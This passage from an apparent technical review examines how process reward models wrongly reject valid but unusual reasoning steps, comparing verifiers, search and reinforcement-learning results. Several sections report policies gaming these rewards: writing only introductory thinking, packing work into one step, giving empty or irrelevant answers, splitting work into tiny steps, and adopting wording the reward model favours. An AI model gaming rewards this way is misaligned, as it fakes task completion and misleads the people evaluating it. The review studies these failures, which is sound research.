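| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Legal, but makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Legal, but the solver must later return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
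| Legal, but not part of any shortest solution | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest solution | 1 |

These labels do not depend on a completer's ability or a rater's patience, and a valid detour gets a fairly high label. The scale still mixes validity with usefulness, because a legal move into a dead end gets only 0.25. Pisano and Navigli generated almost a million steps labeled this way and report that adding them to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd improved PRMs in mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. The added steps describe blocks and parcels and look little like mathematical solutions, so familiar style is unlikely to explain the gain in mathematics.

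Their procedure labels several possible next steps at each point in a solution but always continues from one of the best. The data therefore include single detours but no solutions that continue from one, so a PRM trained on them has no examples of an unusual approach succeeding after its first step.

### Larger and stronger verifiers

To test the effect of a verifier's ability alone, researchers would train verifiers of different strength on the same step labels. A rough substitute is to compare general models from one family, which Zheng and colleagues prompted to judge ProcessBench solutions. The comparison is rough because none of these models is a PRM. Zhu and colleagues reproduce the results for four sizes of Qwen2.5. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of correct solutions the model accepted, and the second is the percentage of flawed solutions in which it located the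 first error.

| Model | GSM8K | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.2 / 40.6 | 33.9 / 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 94.8 / 54.6 | 78.8 / 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 97.9 / 49.3 | 95.9 / 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 96.9 / 62.8 | 92.6 / 38.7 |

The 14-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate for correct solutions is 16 points lower on olympiad problems than on grade-school problems, while the 72-billion-parameter model's is only 4 points lower. The larger model also finds more errors, so it is not simply more lenient. This supports the ability view. The 32-billion-parameter model is weaker evidence because it accepts even more correct solutions but finds fewer errors than the 14-billion-parameter model. The smallest model fits this view poorly because it rejects two thirds of correct solutions even on grade-school problems.

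The closest comparison among PRMs is between two trained on PRM800K. She et al. report that Llemma-PRM800K-7B accepts 25.1% of correct olympiad solutions, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K accepts 87.3%. The two PRMs locate about the same share of first errors, 33.1% and 35.7%. Their base models are similar in size, but Qwen2.5-Math is much stronger at mathematics. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base model, because the Llemma PRM learned only from the easier problems in PRM800K, those at difficulty levels 1 to 3. However, the difficulty of the training problems is probably not the only cause, since even on grade-school problems the Llemma PRM accepts only 71.0% of correct solutions, compared with 95.3% for the Qwen PRM.

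Models trained to reason at length before answering can do better still. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, which was prompted rather than trained as a PRM, accepted 95.6% of the correct olympiad solutions and located 80.2% of the first errors. But reasoning at length is not enough by itself. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, has a much higher F1 score than any PRM in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, yet it rejected 45.4% of the correct olympiad solutions.

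### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

R-PRM, the generative verifier that She and colleagues built, applies the same idea to step scoring. For each step, it writes an analysis that reviews the earlier steps, identifies what the current step is for and where its data come from, checks that it is consistent with what came before, and checks the calculation. It then answers "yes" or "no". Because two analyses of the same step can differ, R-PRM writes K of them and averages the probability of "yes":

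score = (1/K) · Σ P("yes" | problem, steps so far, analysis k)

The reported results use ten analyses per step.

Training had two stages. First, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, wrote four analyses of each PRM800K case. The researchers kept the roughly 289,000 analyses whose verdict matched the human label and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to write similar ones. They then used direct preference optimisation on pairs of analyses, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict, to make the verifier favour reasoning that leads to the human label.

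The natural comparison is with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which has the same base model and source of human labels but scores steps directly. The table again shows how often each model accepts correct solutions and locates first errors.

| Verifier | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Average F1, all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scorer | 95.3 / 53.1 | 87.3 / 35.7 | 56.5 |
| R-PRM, first stage | 92.7 / 66.2 | 77.3 / 48.6 | 65.2 |
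| R-PRM, both stages | 91.7 / 72.0 | 67.8 / 60.2 | 70.4 |

(The paper prints 58.5 for the direct scorer's average, but its four scores average 56.5, so the improvement is about two points larger than the paper claims.)

The gain in F1 comes entirely from finding more errors. Writing out the reasoning also made this verifier reject more correct olympiad solutions, with the rate rising from 12.7% to 22.7% and then to 32.2%. By the formula used earlier for longer solutions, this means it rejected about 1.5%, 2.9% and 4.4% of correct steps. GenPRM-7B shows the same pattern on PRMBench, where it caught most of the wrong steps but accepted only about half of the correct ones.

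R-PRM may reject some correct solutions because its analyses contain mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that generative verifiers often rejected a correct solution to a hard problem after getting the problem wrong themselves. R-PRM's training may also contribute. When prompted as a judge, the Llama model that wrote its training analyses accepted 94.1% of the correct olympiad solutions but located only 31.0% of the first errors. R-PRM is much stricter than this teacher, so the limits of what the teacher could follow do not fully explain its false rejections.

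The comparison is also confounded, because the analyses are new data from a stronger model. An improvement could come from the reasoning itself or from what the verifier learned from the Llama model's text. Separating the two would require training a version on analyses that the 7-billion-parameter model wrote itself.

R-PRM was less prone to reject correct steps in PRMBench's alternative solutions, which QwQ wrote. It scored 98.3 after the first stage and 99.1 after the second, compared with 99.8 for the direct scorer. If these are F1 scores for correct steps alone, R-PRM rejected about 3.3% and then 1.8% of the steps, and the direct scorer 0.4%. The second stage reduced false rejection on these solutions but increased it on olympiad problems. This further suggests that difficulty, rather than a new writer, causes most of R-PRM's false rejections.

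*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of video questions, illustrates that greater ability can remove one of a verifier's surface preferences and leave another. Each verifier watches a video and chooses among candidate answers labelled with letters. On one five-option benchmark, the weakest verifier, Phi-3.5-Vision, chose the first option up to 8.0 percentage points more often than that option was correct, while every more capable verifier stayed within 1.4 points. But verifiers at every level of ability, including the strongest, tended to avoid the last option. The study is only a loose analogy, not evidence about false rejection, because answer positions are very different from unusual steps.

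*Selecting or Solving?* also separates a verifier's ability to judge candidate answers from its ability to answer the question itself. It subtracts the verifier's accuracy when answering alone from its accuracy when it sees the candidates. On the paper's main benchmark, this difference was smaller for stronger verifiers because they could answer more of the questions alone. A mathematical verifier could likewise accept an unusual solution because the final answer matches its own. It would then reject fewer correct solutions without being any better at following unusual steps. Scoring the steps before the answer appears would help to distinguish following the steps from matching the answer.

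### Reference solutions

Giving the verifier a reference solution is a way to make up for its limited ability with fewer resources. The reference supplies the answer and one complete argument, so the verifier no longer has to solve the problem itself. But it shows only one familiar approach, which may bring back the problem of narrow data.

Suppose a grading scheme for the five-number problem follows the usual solution and awards credit for the total of 264. The parity solution reaches 57 without calculating that total. A grader who looks for each line of the reference would mark a step as missing, although the argument is complete. A grader who uses the reference only to confirm the answer, 57, would avoid this mistake but would have to follow the parity argument without the reference's help.

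Researchers could measure the effect of a reference solution by having the same graders judge the same valid solutions with and without it. If, when graders have the reference, they wrongly reject fewer of the solutions that follow it and more of those that don't, they are matching solutions to the reference instead of judging whether they are correct.

### Tools and formal proofs

External tools can settle some questions that a verifier cannot. For the five-number problem, a short program can try all 3,628,800 ways of matching the ten sums to the ten pairs and confirm that only 50, 51, 52, 54 and 57 work. A verifier whose training did not cover the uniqueness theorem could then accept the conclusion. The program would not show that the theorem exists or that the solver cited it correctly.

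TIM-PRM, the verifier that Kuang and colleagues built for problems with images, uses a tool in this way. For each step, it plans what to check, sends the tool a question, reads the reply, writes an analysis and gives a verdict. The question must be open, because a model asked to confirm a claim tends to agree with it. If a step describes a graph as a parabola, for example, the question is what shape the graph has.

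This procedure is meant mainly to prevent false acceptance. A tool can correct a false description of a graph, but a restatement of the problem contains little for a tool to check. Avoiding the rejection of valid first steps, a common VisualPRM mistake, therefore depends on the written analysis and the labels behind it.

TIM-PRM's training data retains some of the old labeling problem because Kuang and colleagues filter examples by agreement with confident labels from sampled completions, the same method they blame for the rejected first steps. They also give extra weight to solutions that contain errors, which may make the verifier stricter. The 8-billion-parameter TIM-PRM scored 61.7 on their benchmark, barely ahead of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of the same size, at 61.1. At 2 billion parameters the gap was much larger, 60.3 against 51.1. Tools and training together seem to help weak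 verifiers most, although the score does not separate wrongly rejected steps from wrongly accepted ones.

Formal proof checkers offer a stronger guarantee. In a system such as Lean, a proof is written in a formal language, and a small program checks that each statement follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The checker has no training data that could bias it toward familiar methods. Any proof it accepts is valid for the statement being proved, even if nobody has tried the method before.

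The guarantee covers only the formal version, so a person or program must first translate the problem and the solution. This translation can go wrong, as it can with the parity argument. If the translator declares the five numbers to be integers, the checker can accept the remark that two or three of them are odd, but it will miss the gap in any solution that does not first prove the numbers are whole. If the translator declares them to be real numbers, the remark makes no sense until the solution proves they are whole.

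Choices of notation can also change what a statement means. Lean's division of natural numbers discards the remainder, so a translator that uses it turns the false step 1057 / 4 = 264 into a true statement. The checker then correctly accepts a statement that the solver did not make.

Translation can also bring back false rejection. A step may be valid even when an automatic system fails to formalise it or find a proof of it. Suppose the system succeeds with 90% of familiar valid steps but only 40% of unusual ones, because the translator has seen fewer examples of them. If developers treat every failure as an error in the step, the system falsely rejects 10% of the familiar steps and 60% of the unusual ones, even though the checker never makes a mistake. They can avoid this by rejecting only the steps that the system proves false, but a person or a PRM must then judge those it can neither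 prove nor disprove.

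## What wrongful rejection costs in search and in training

In best-of-N selection, a false rejection loses a correct solution only if another solution outranks it. In beam search, a false rejection at any step can end the path. In training, the policy learns to avoid the rejected step, so the error also affects later problems.

### Surviving every step

Suppose a valid but unusual path has a 0.9 chance of staying in the beam at each step, independently of the other steps. Its chance of surviving ten steps is

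0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so the search loses it about two times in three. Over twenty steps, the chance of survival falls to 12%.

Errors also add up in best-of-N under the minimum rule, but best-of-N compares the solution only once, against other finished solutions. Beam search compares it ten times, and some of the competing paths do not yet contain their mistakes. A wrong path whose early steps score well can displace the valid path at step two and then fail at step six, when the valid path is no longer available.

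The 35% figure assumes that the PRM accepts or rejects each step independently, which is false when it scores a path's steps consistently high or low. Suppose half of the unusual paths always survive and the other half have an 80% chance of surviving each step. The average chance of surviving the first step is still 90%, but the average chance of surviving all ten is now 55%. For the paths that can be rejected, it is 11%.

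The PRM's errors can also be correlated across paths. If the policy starts five valid paths and each has an independent 35% chance of surviving, at least one survives 88% of the time. If all five use the same method and the PRM either accepts or rejects that method as a whole, the chance that at least one survives stays at 35%. Extra samples therefore protect against random errors much better than against a consistent bias.

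### Valid paths lost in beam search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the policy generates the same number of full solutions without a verifier. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one final solution is correct. The policies were fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They trained PRMs on the Math-Shepherd labels and also trained outcome value models (OVMs), which learn from final answers to estimate a partial solution's chance of success.

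On grade-school problems, PRM-guided search led repeated sampling by over 20 points when each method produced one solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. The reversal was larger on MATH. The table shows search's coverage minus repeated sampling's, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath at each difficulty level.

| Verifier and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
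|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |
| OVM, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| OVM, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |

Yu and colleagues examined failed OVM-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. In 77% to 89% of them, the verifier discarded every valid path at some step. In the rest, the policy failed to produce a valid path at some step. Yu and colleagues expect the policy to fail about as often in PRM-guided search, but did not measure this.

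They also counted a path as valid if at least one of 4 continuations (16 for MATH) reached the right answer. Because this Monte Carlo label depends on sampled continuations, some of the most unusual correct paths may be missing from the count.

For both kinds of verifier, Yu and colleagues looked separately at the first selection, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, a perfect selector would have kept a valid path on more problems, but the real verifiers improved only slightly, levelled off or got worse. One reason may be that a larger pool contains more wrong steps with high scores. Suppose the policy writes a certain valid step only once, and 5% of the other candidates outscore it. In a pool of 64, about three candidates score higher, so the step stays in a beam of eight, but in a pool of 256 about thirteen do, and it drops out.

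The PRM's deficit grew only slightly on difficulty levels left out of its training. Leaving out Level 4 raised the deficit on Level 4 at 32 solutions from 43.8 to 46.1 points. Leaving out Level 5 raised the deficit on Level 5 from 37.8 to 39.1 points.

In another test, Yu and colleagues picked candidates at random, with probabilities that depended only weakly on the OVM's scores. At the weakest setting, a candidate with a score of 1 was about 11% more likely to be picked than one with a score of 0. This nearly random choice kept a valid path more often than strict ranking did, by 6.1 points on MATH. Random picks are probably more varied than the eight best-scored candidates, so at least one is more likely to be valid.

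Better verifiers may not produce losses of the same size. Yu and colleagues found that the Math-Shepherd data was noisy and missing some labels, and they did not test larger verifiers or larger training sets.

### How a low score makes a step rarer

Beam search doesn't change the policy, so a better PRM can later recover a method that the old one wrongly rejected. But reinforcement learning updates the policy after each batch of solutions, raising the probability of steps with above-average rewards and lowering the probability of the others.

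Suppose the policy opens the five-number problem with the parity remark in 10% of its attempts and with the total of 264 in the other 90%. The PRM gives the remark 0.2 and the total 0.9. In a simple form of the update, each round multiplies the odds of the parity opening by

exp(0.2 − 0.9) ≈ 0.50

After five rounds, only about 3 in 1,000 new solutions open with parity, down from 100 at the start. A developer who labels the 1,000 solutions to correct the PRM therefore finds only about three examples of its mistake. If the PRM instead accepts a wrong step, the policy writes that step more and more often, which gives the developer plenty of examples.

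Rejecting whole solutions can remove the training signal altogether. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several solutions to the same problem. A solution with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If one solution in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, so training strongly reinforces it. If the verifier wrongly rejects that solution, all eight rewards are 0 and the problem provides no training signal. *TinyV* (2025), which studies false rejections by programs that check final answers, therefore measures training efficiency by the share of problems with mixed results. The loss is greatest on hard problems, where a group seldom contains a second correct solution.

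### Which error does more harm in training

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, most of them rewards for final answers or working programs. If errors are random, let a be the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts and b the share of correct ones that it rejects. On average, a correct solution then earns more than a wrong one by

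J = 1 − a − b

The two errors count equally in this formula. Learning slows as J shrinks, stops at 0 and goes in the wrong direction below 0. In practice, false acceptance seems to do somewhat more harm. In one set of programming experiments in the review, the policy scored 20.8 with a perfect verifier. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

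Rejecting unusual steps is a systematic error rather than a random one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied systematic errors by building them into a checker for sums of decimal numbers. In one test, the checker rejected every correct answer that used a common way of displaying formulas. The policy stopped using that format, then learned normally and ended close to the accuracy of training without errors. False acceptances did more damage. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too low. When it accepted anything containing "python", the policy learned to write imitation code with arbitrary results, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

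False rejection therefore mainly slowed training in this experiment, but only because the policy could stop using the rejected format and still solve every problem. A policy that stops using an unusual method can still solve problems that a familiar method also solves, but not those that require the unusual one.

Wrongful rejection appears to affect hard problems most. In another result from the review, one verifier without access to reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. If it accepted 30% of wrong responses in both groups, J (the acceptance rate for correct responses minus the rate for wrong ones) would be 0.69 on the easy problems and 0.21 on the hard ones. The policy would then learn about a third as fast on the hard problems, where it most needs to improve.

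The best available comparison for PRMs comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who trained one small policy with PRISM's scores and another with those of the original, more lenient PRM. The policy trained with PRISM did better on grade-school problems but slightly worse on olympiad problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the original PRM's run fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on the grade-school problems. If both runs started from the same policy, PRISM's run also collapsed, though less severely, to 42.5%.

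### Reward hacking with PRMs

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to reward three Qwen policies. They describe three kinds of reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores without solving problems:

- The policy writes introductory thinking, which the PRM scores highly, and never gets to the solution.
- The policy puts everything into one very long step.
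- The policy writes an empty answer or an irrelevant phrase such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday."

They trace the first kind to the usual practice of summing the rewards of all later steps, which lets a policy raise its total reward with any high-scoring step. Training with summed rewards collapsed at the 25th update. By the 80th, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, below the untrained policy's 39.5%.

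To fix this, they use the lowest score instead. Every step up to the worst one receives the worst step's reward, and later steps receive 0. Training then stayed stable for over 200 updates, and the best saved version of the policy averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding final answers alone. It also took only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy. But the third kind of hacking still began at update 270.

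Using the lowest score instead of the sum makes each false rejection more harmful, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose a PRM gives nine steps of a correct ten-step solution a reward of 0.5 each, and gives the parity remark, at step 3, −0.6. With summed rewards, the remark and the steps after it are worth 2.9 in total, compared with 4.0 if the PRM had accepted the remark. With the lowest score, the remark and the two steps before it are each worth −0.6, compared with 0.5, and the seven valid steps after it are worth 0.

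The second kind of hacking could also be a way around rejection, because a solution with one step has only one chance of a low score. Cheng and colleagues instead attribute it to a baseline in their calculation that penalised solutions with many steps. But Gadetsky and colleagues saw similar behaviour. Their supervised PRM led a policy to write empty or nonsensical answers. With a PRM trained on labels from their unsupervised one, the policy stopped writing such answers and put its full solution into a single long step. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) likewise reports that policies turn to cautious, concise answers that give the PRM little to examine.

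Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, describe a collapse under process rewards alone. A policy based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote shorter and shorter responses and ended with meaningless strings. They propose that low scores early in a response outweigh a high score later. If the first t tokens have an average advantage of −a and the next has an advantage of b, the opening becomes less likely when

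a · t > b

For example, twenty tokens at −0.1 each outweigh one at +1. An unusual opening with low scores could disappear in this way even if the PRM gives high scores to every later step. But *PRPO* supports this explanation with only one experiment. The explanation would also apply if every process reward were accurate, so the collapse is not evidence of false rejection.

The remedy in *PRPO* is to add an outcome term to each step's standardised score:

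advantage = (PRM score − 0.5) / 0.289 + (outcome reward − group average)

If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct solution has an outcome term of 0.75. A valid step with a PRM score of 0.3 has an advantage of about +0.06, so the correct answer barely offsets the low score. At a PRM score of 0.2, the advantage is −0.29, so training makes the step less likely even though the solution is correct.

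In most of these cases, the PRM falsely accepts empty, irrelevant or unfinished work by giving it high scores. These are good reasons not to train on PRM scores alone, but they do not show that valid unusual methods disappear.

### Correct steps in failed solutions

Rewarding only the final answer avoids the PRM's errors, but it gives no credit to the correct steps in a failed solution. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions from a Qwen policy in training. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and on average 34% of the steps came before it.

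The count depends on how accurately Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located the errors. In a check of 300 solutions, it marked the same first error as OpenAI's o1 model in 60.3% of cases and an earlier step in 25.0%. The true share of correct steps may therefore be higher, though o1 also makes mistakes.

In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the limit of (eˣ − cos x − x)/x² as x approaches 0. One solution applies L'Hôpital's rule twice and gets the right answer, 1. Another expands eˣ and cos x as Taylor series, also a valid method, but makes a mistake when collecting terms and gets 3/2. An outcome reward makes every step of the second solution less likely, including the correct expansions.

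This penalty partly cancels out over many samples because the same steps also earn rewards in solutions that succeed. On average, a step becomes more common if the policy succeeds more often after taking it than after taking the alternatives. A valid method that the policy cannot yet carry out therefore becomes rarer, much as it would under Monte Carlo labels.

*Save the Good Prefix* instead uses the PRM only on failed solutions, to find the first error, and rewards part of what comes before it. At the researchers' cut-off of 0.8, the PRM flagged a correct step too early in 25.0% of failed ProcessBench solutions and flagged the error too late in 7.3%. Early flags can still hurt unusual steps, because a falsely rejected step earns nothing, though the researchers call these flags harmless because the policy is still rewarded only for correct steps. An outcome reward would also give the rejected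 step nothing, since the solution failed, and a correct solution keeps its full reward whatever its method. The design therefore limits the damage from false rejection to roughly what outcome-only training already causes.

The policy also learned to exploit this scheme. When the researchers rewarded everything before the first error, it split its work into many tiny steps, which increased its reward. They stopped this by giving no reward for the last stretch before the error.

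The evidence that correct openings are valuable is not entirely clear. On 8 of 30 AIME 2025 questions, the policy failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed solution. But it generated 32 continuations from each opening, which could mean up to 1,024 further attempts per question, so some of the eight successes may come from the extra attempts alone.

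Outcome rewards also give no signal when every attempt fails. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a known correct solution to each group of attempts. In mathematics, this would favour that solution's method over any other.

### Do policies lose unusual methods?

Researchers usually measure diversity indirectly with pass@K, the share of problems a policy solves at least once in K attempts. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), earlier studies found that training on verifiable outcomes can raise pass@1 but lower pass@K for large K, which suggests that policies concentrate on fewer successful paths.

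*Save the Good Prefix* compares training with and without a PRM. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@128 in percent, averaged over AIME 2024 and 2025.

| Policy | Before training | Outcome reward | Outcome mixed with average PRM score | PRM used only to find first errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 6.5 / 47.0 | 15.4 / 49.9 | 12.4 / 46.5 | 17.4 / 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 / 48.6 | 19.1 / 53.3 | 16.0 / 53.6 | 20.5 / 59.9 |
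| Qwen3-4B | 18.6 / 64.1 | 28.1 / 68.1 | 20.3 / 65.3 | 29.5 / 70.6 |

Outcome rewards did not reduce pass@128 here. Mixing in PRM scores gave a lower pass@128 than outcome rewards alone for two of the three policies, which is consistent with those policies losing some solution methods. But their pass@1 was lower too, so they may simply have learned less. Using the PRM only to find first errors gave the best pass@1 and pass@128, so whether a PRM narrows the range of methods a policy uses may depend on how developers use its scores.

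The pass@K results in *PRPO* are too noisy to add much evidence. On AIME 2024, the policy trained with outcome rewards solved 60.0% of the problems with 32 attempts at each and 56.7% with 64, which could not happen if the 64 attempts included the 32.

Neither paper counted solution methods. A policy can keep a high pass@K while solving every problem in the same way. Suppose its correct solutions to a problem use three methods in shares of 70%, 20% and 10% before training, and 97%, 2% and 1% afterwards. By one standard measure, the exponential of the entropy, the effective number of methods falls from 2.2 to 1.2, yet pass@8 could be near 100% both times. To test the effect of false rejection, researchers would have to sort correct solutions by method before and after training, and check whether the methods that became rare were those the PRM had scored low.

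The evidence that policies change how they write is more direct. Egashira and colleagues observed a rejected format disappear. For PRMs, Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which 43% of a policy's reward gain disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses. The policy had apparently adopted wording that the PRM scored more highly. Neither result involves a change in solution method.

### Retraining the PRM during training

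If a PRM makes more mistakes as the policy changes, developers can keep training it on the policy's new solutions. The training method PRIME updates its PRM along with the policy. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the PRIME results, a PRM left unchanged lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. Cheng and colleagues also recommend alternating between training the PRM and training the policy.

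The benefit for final accuracy is still uncertain. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9% on the five benchmarks. Their own policy averaged 49.3% with an unchanged PRM and 53.3% when they also checked final answers for a tenth of the problems. The comparison is only rough because the training data differed.

Updating the PRM can correct a false rejection only if the policy still writes the step and the new label is right. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an algorithm that, in each round, adds the policy's latest behaviour to a set of negative examples and uses expert demonstrations as positive ones. This keeps the PRM's training data up to date with the policy, but it also labels a valid action as negative if no expert demonstrated it, so the update could strengthen a false rejection.

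*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can settle together into a new form of hacking. They could similarly settle on familiar methods. The policy would stop writing the unusual steps the PRM rejects, and the PRM would then look accurate on everything the policy did write. Developers could guard against this by saving correct solutions from early in training and including them in every PRM update.
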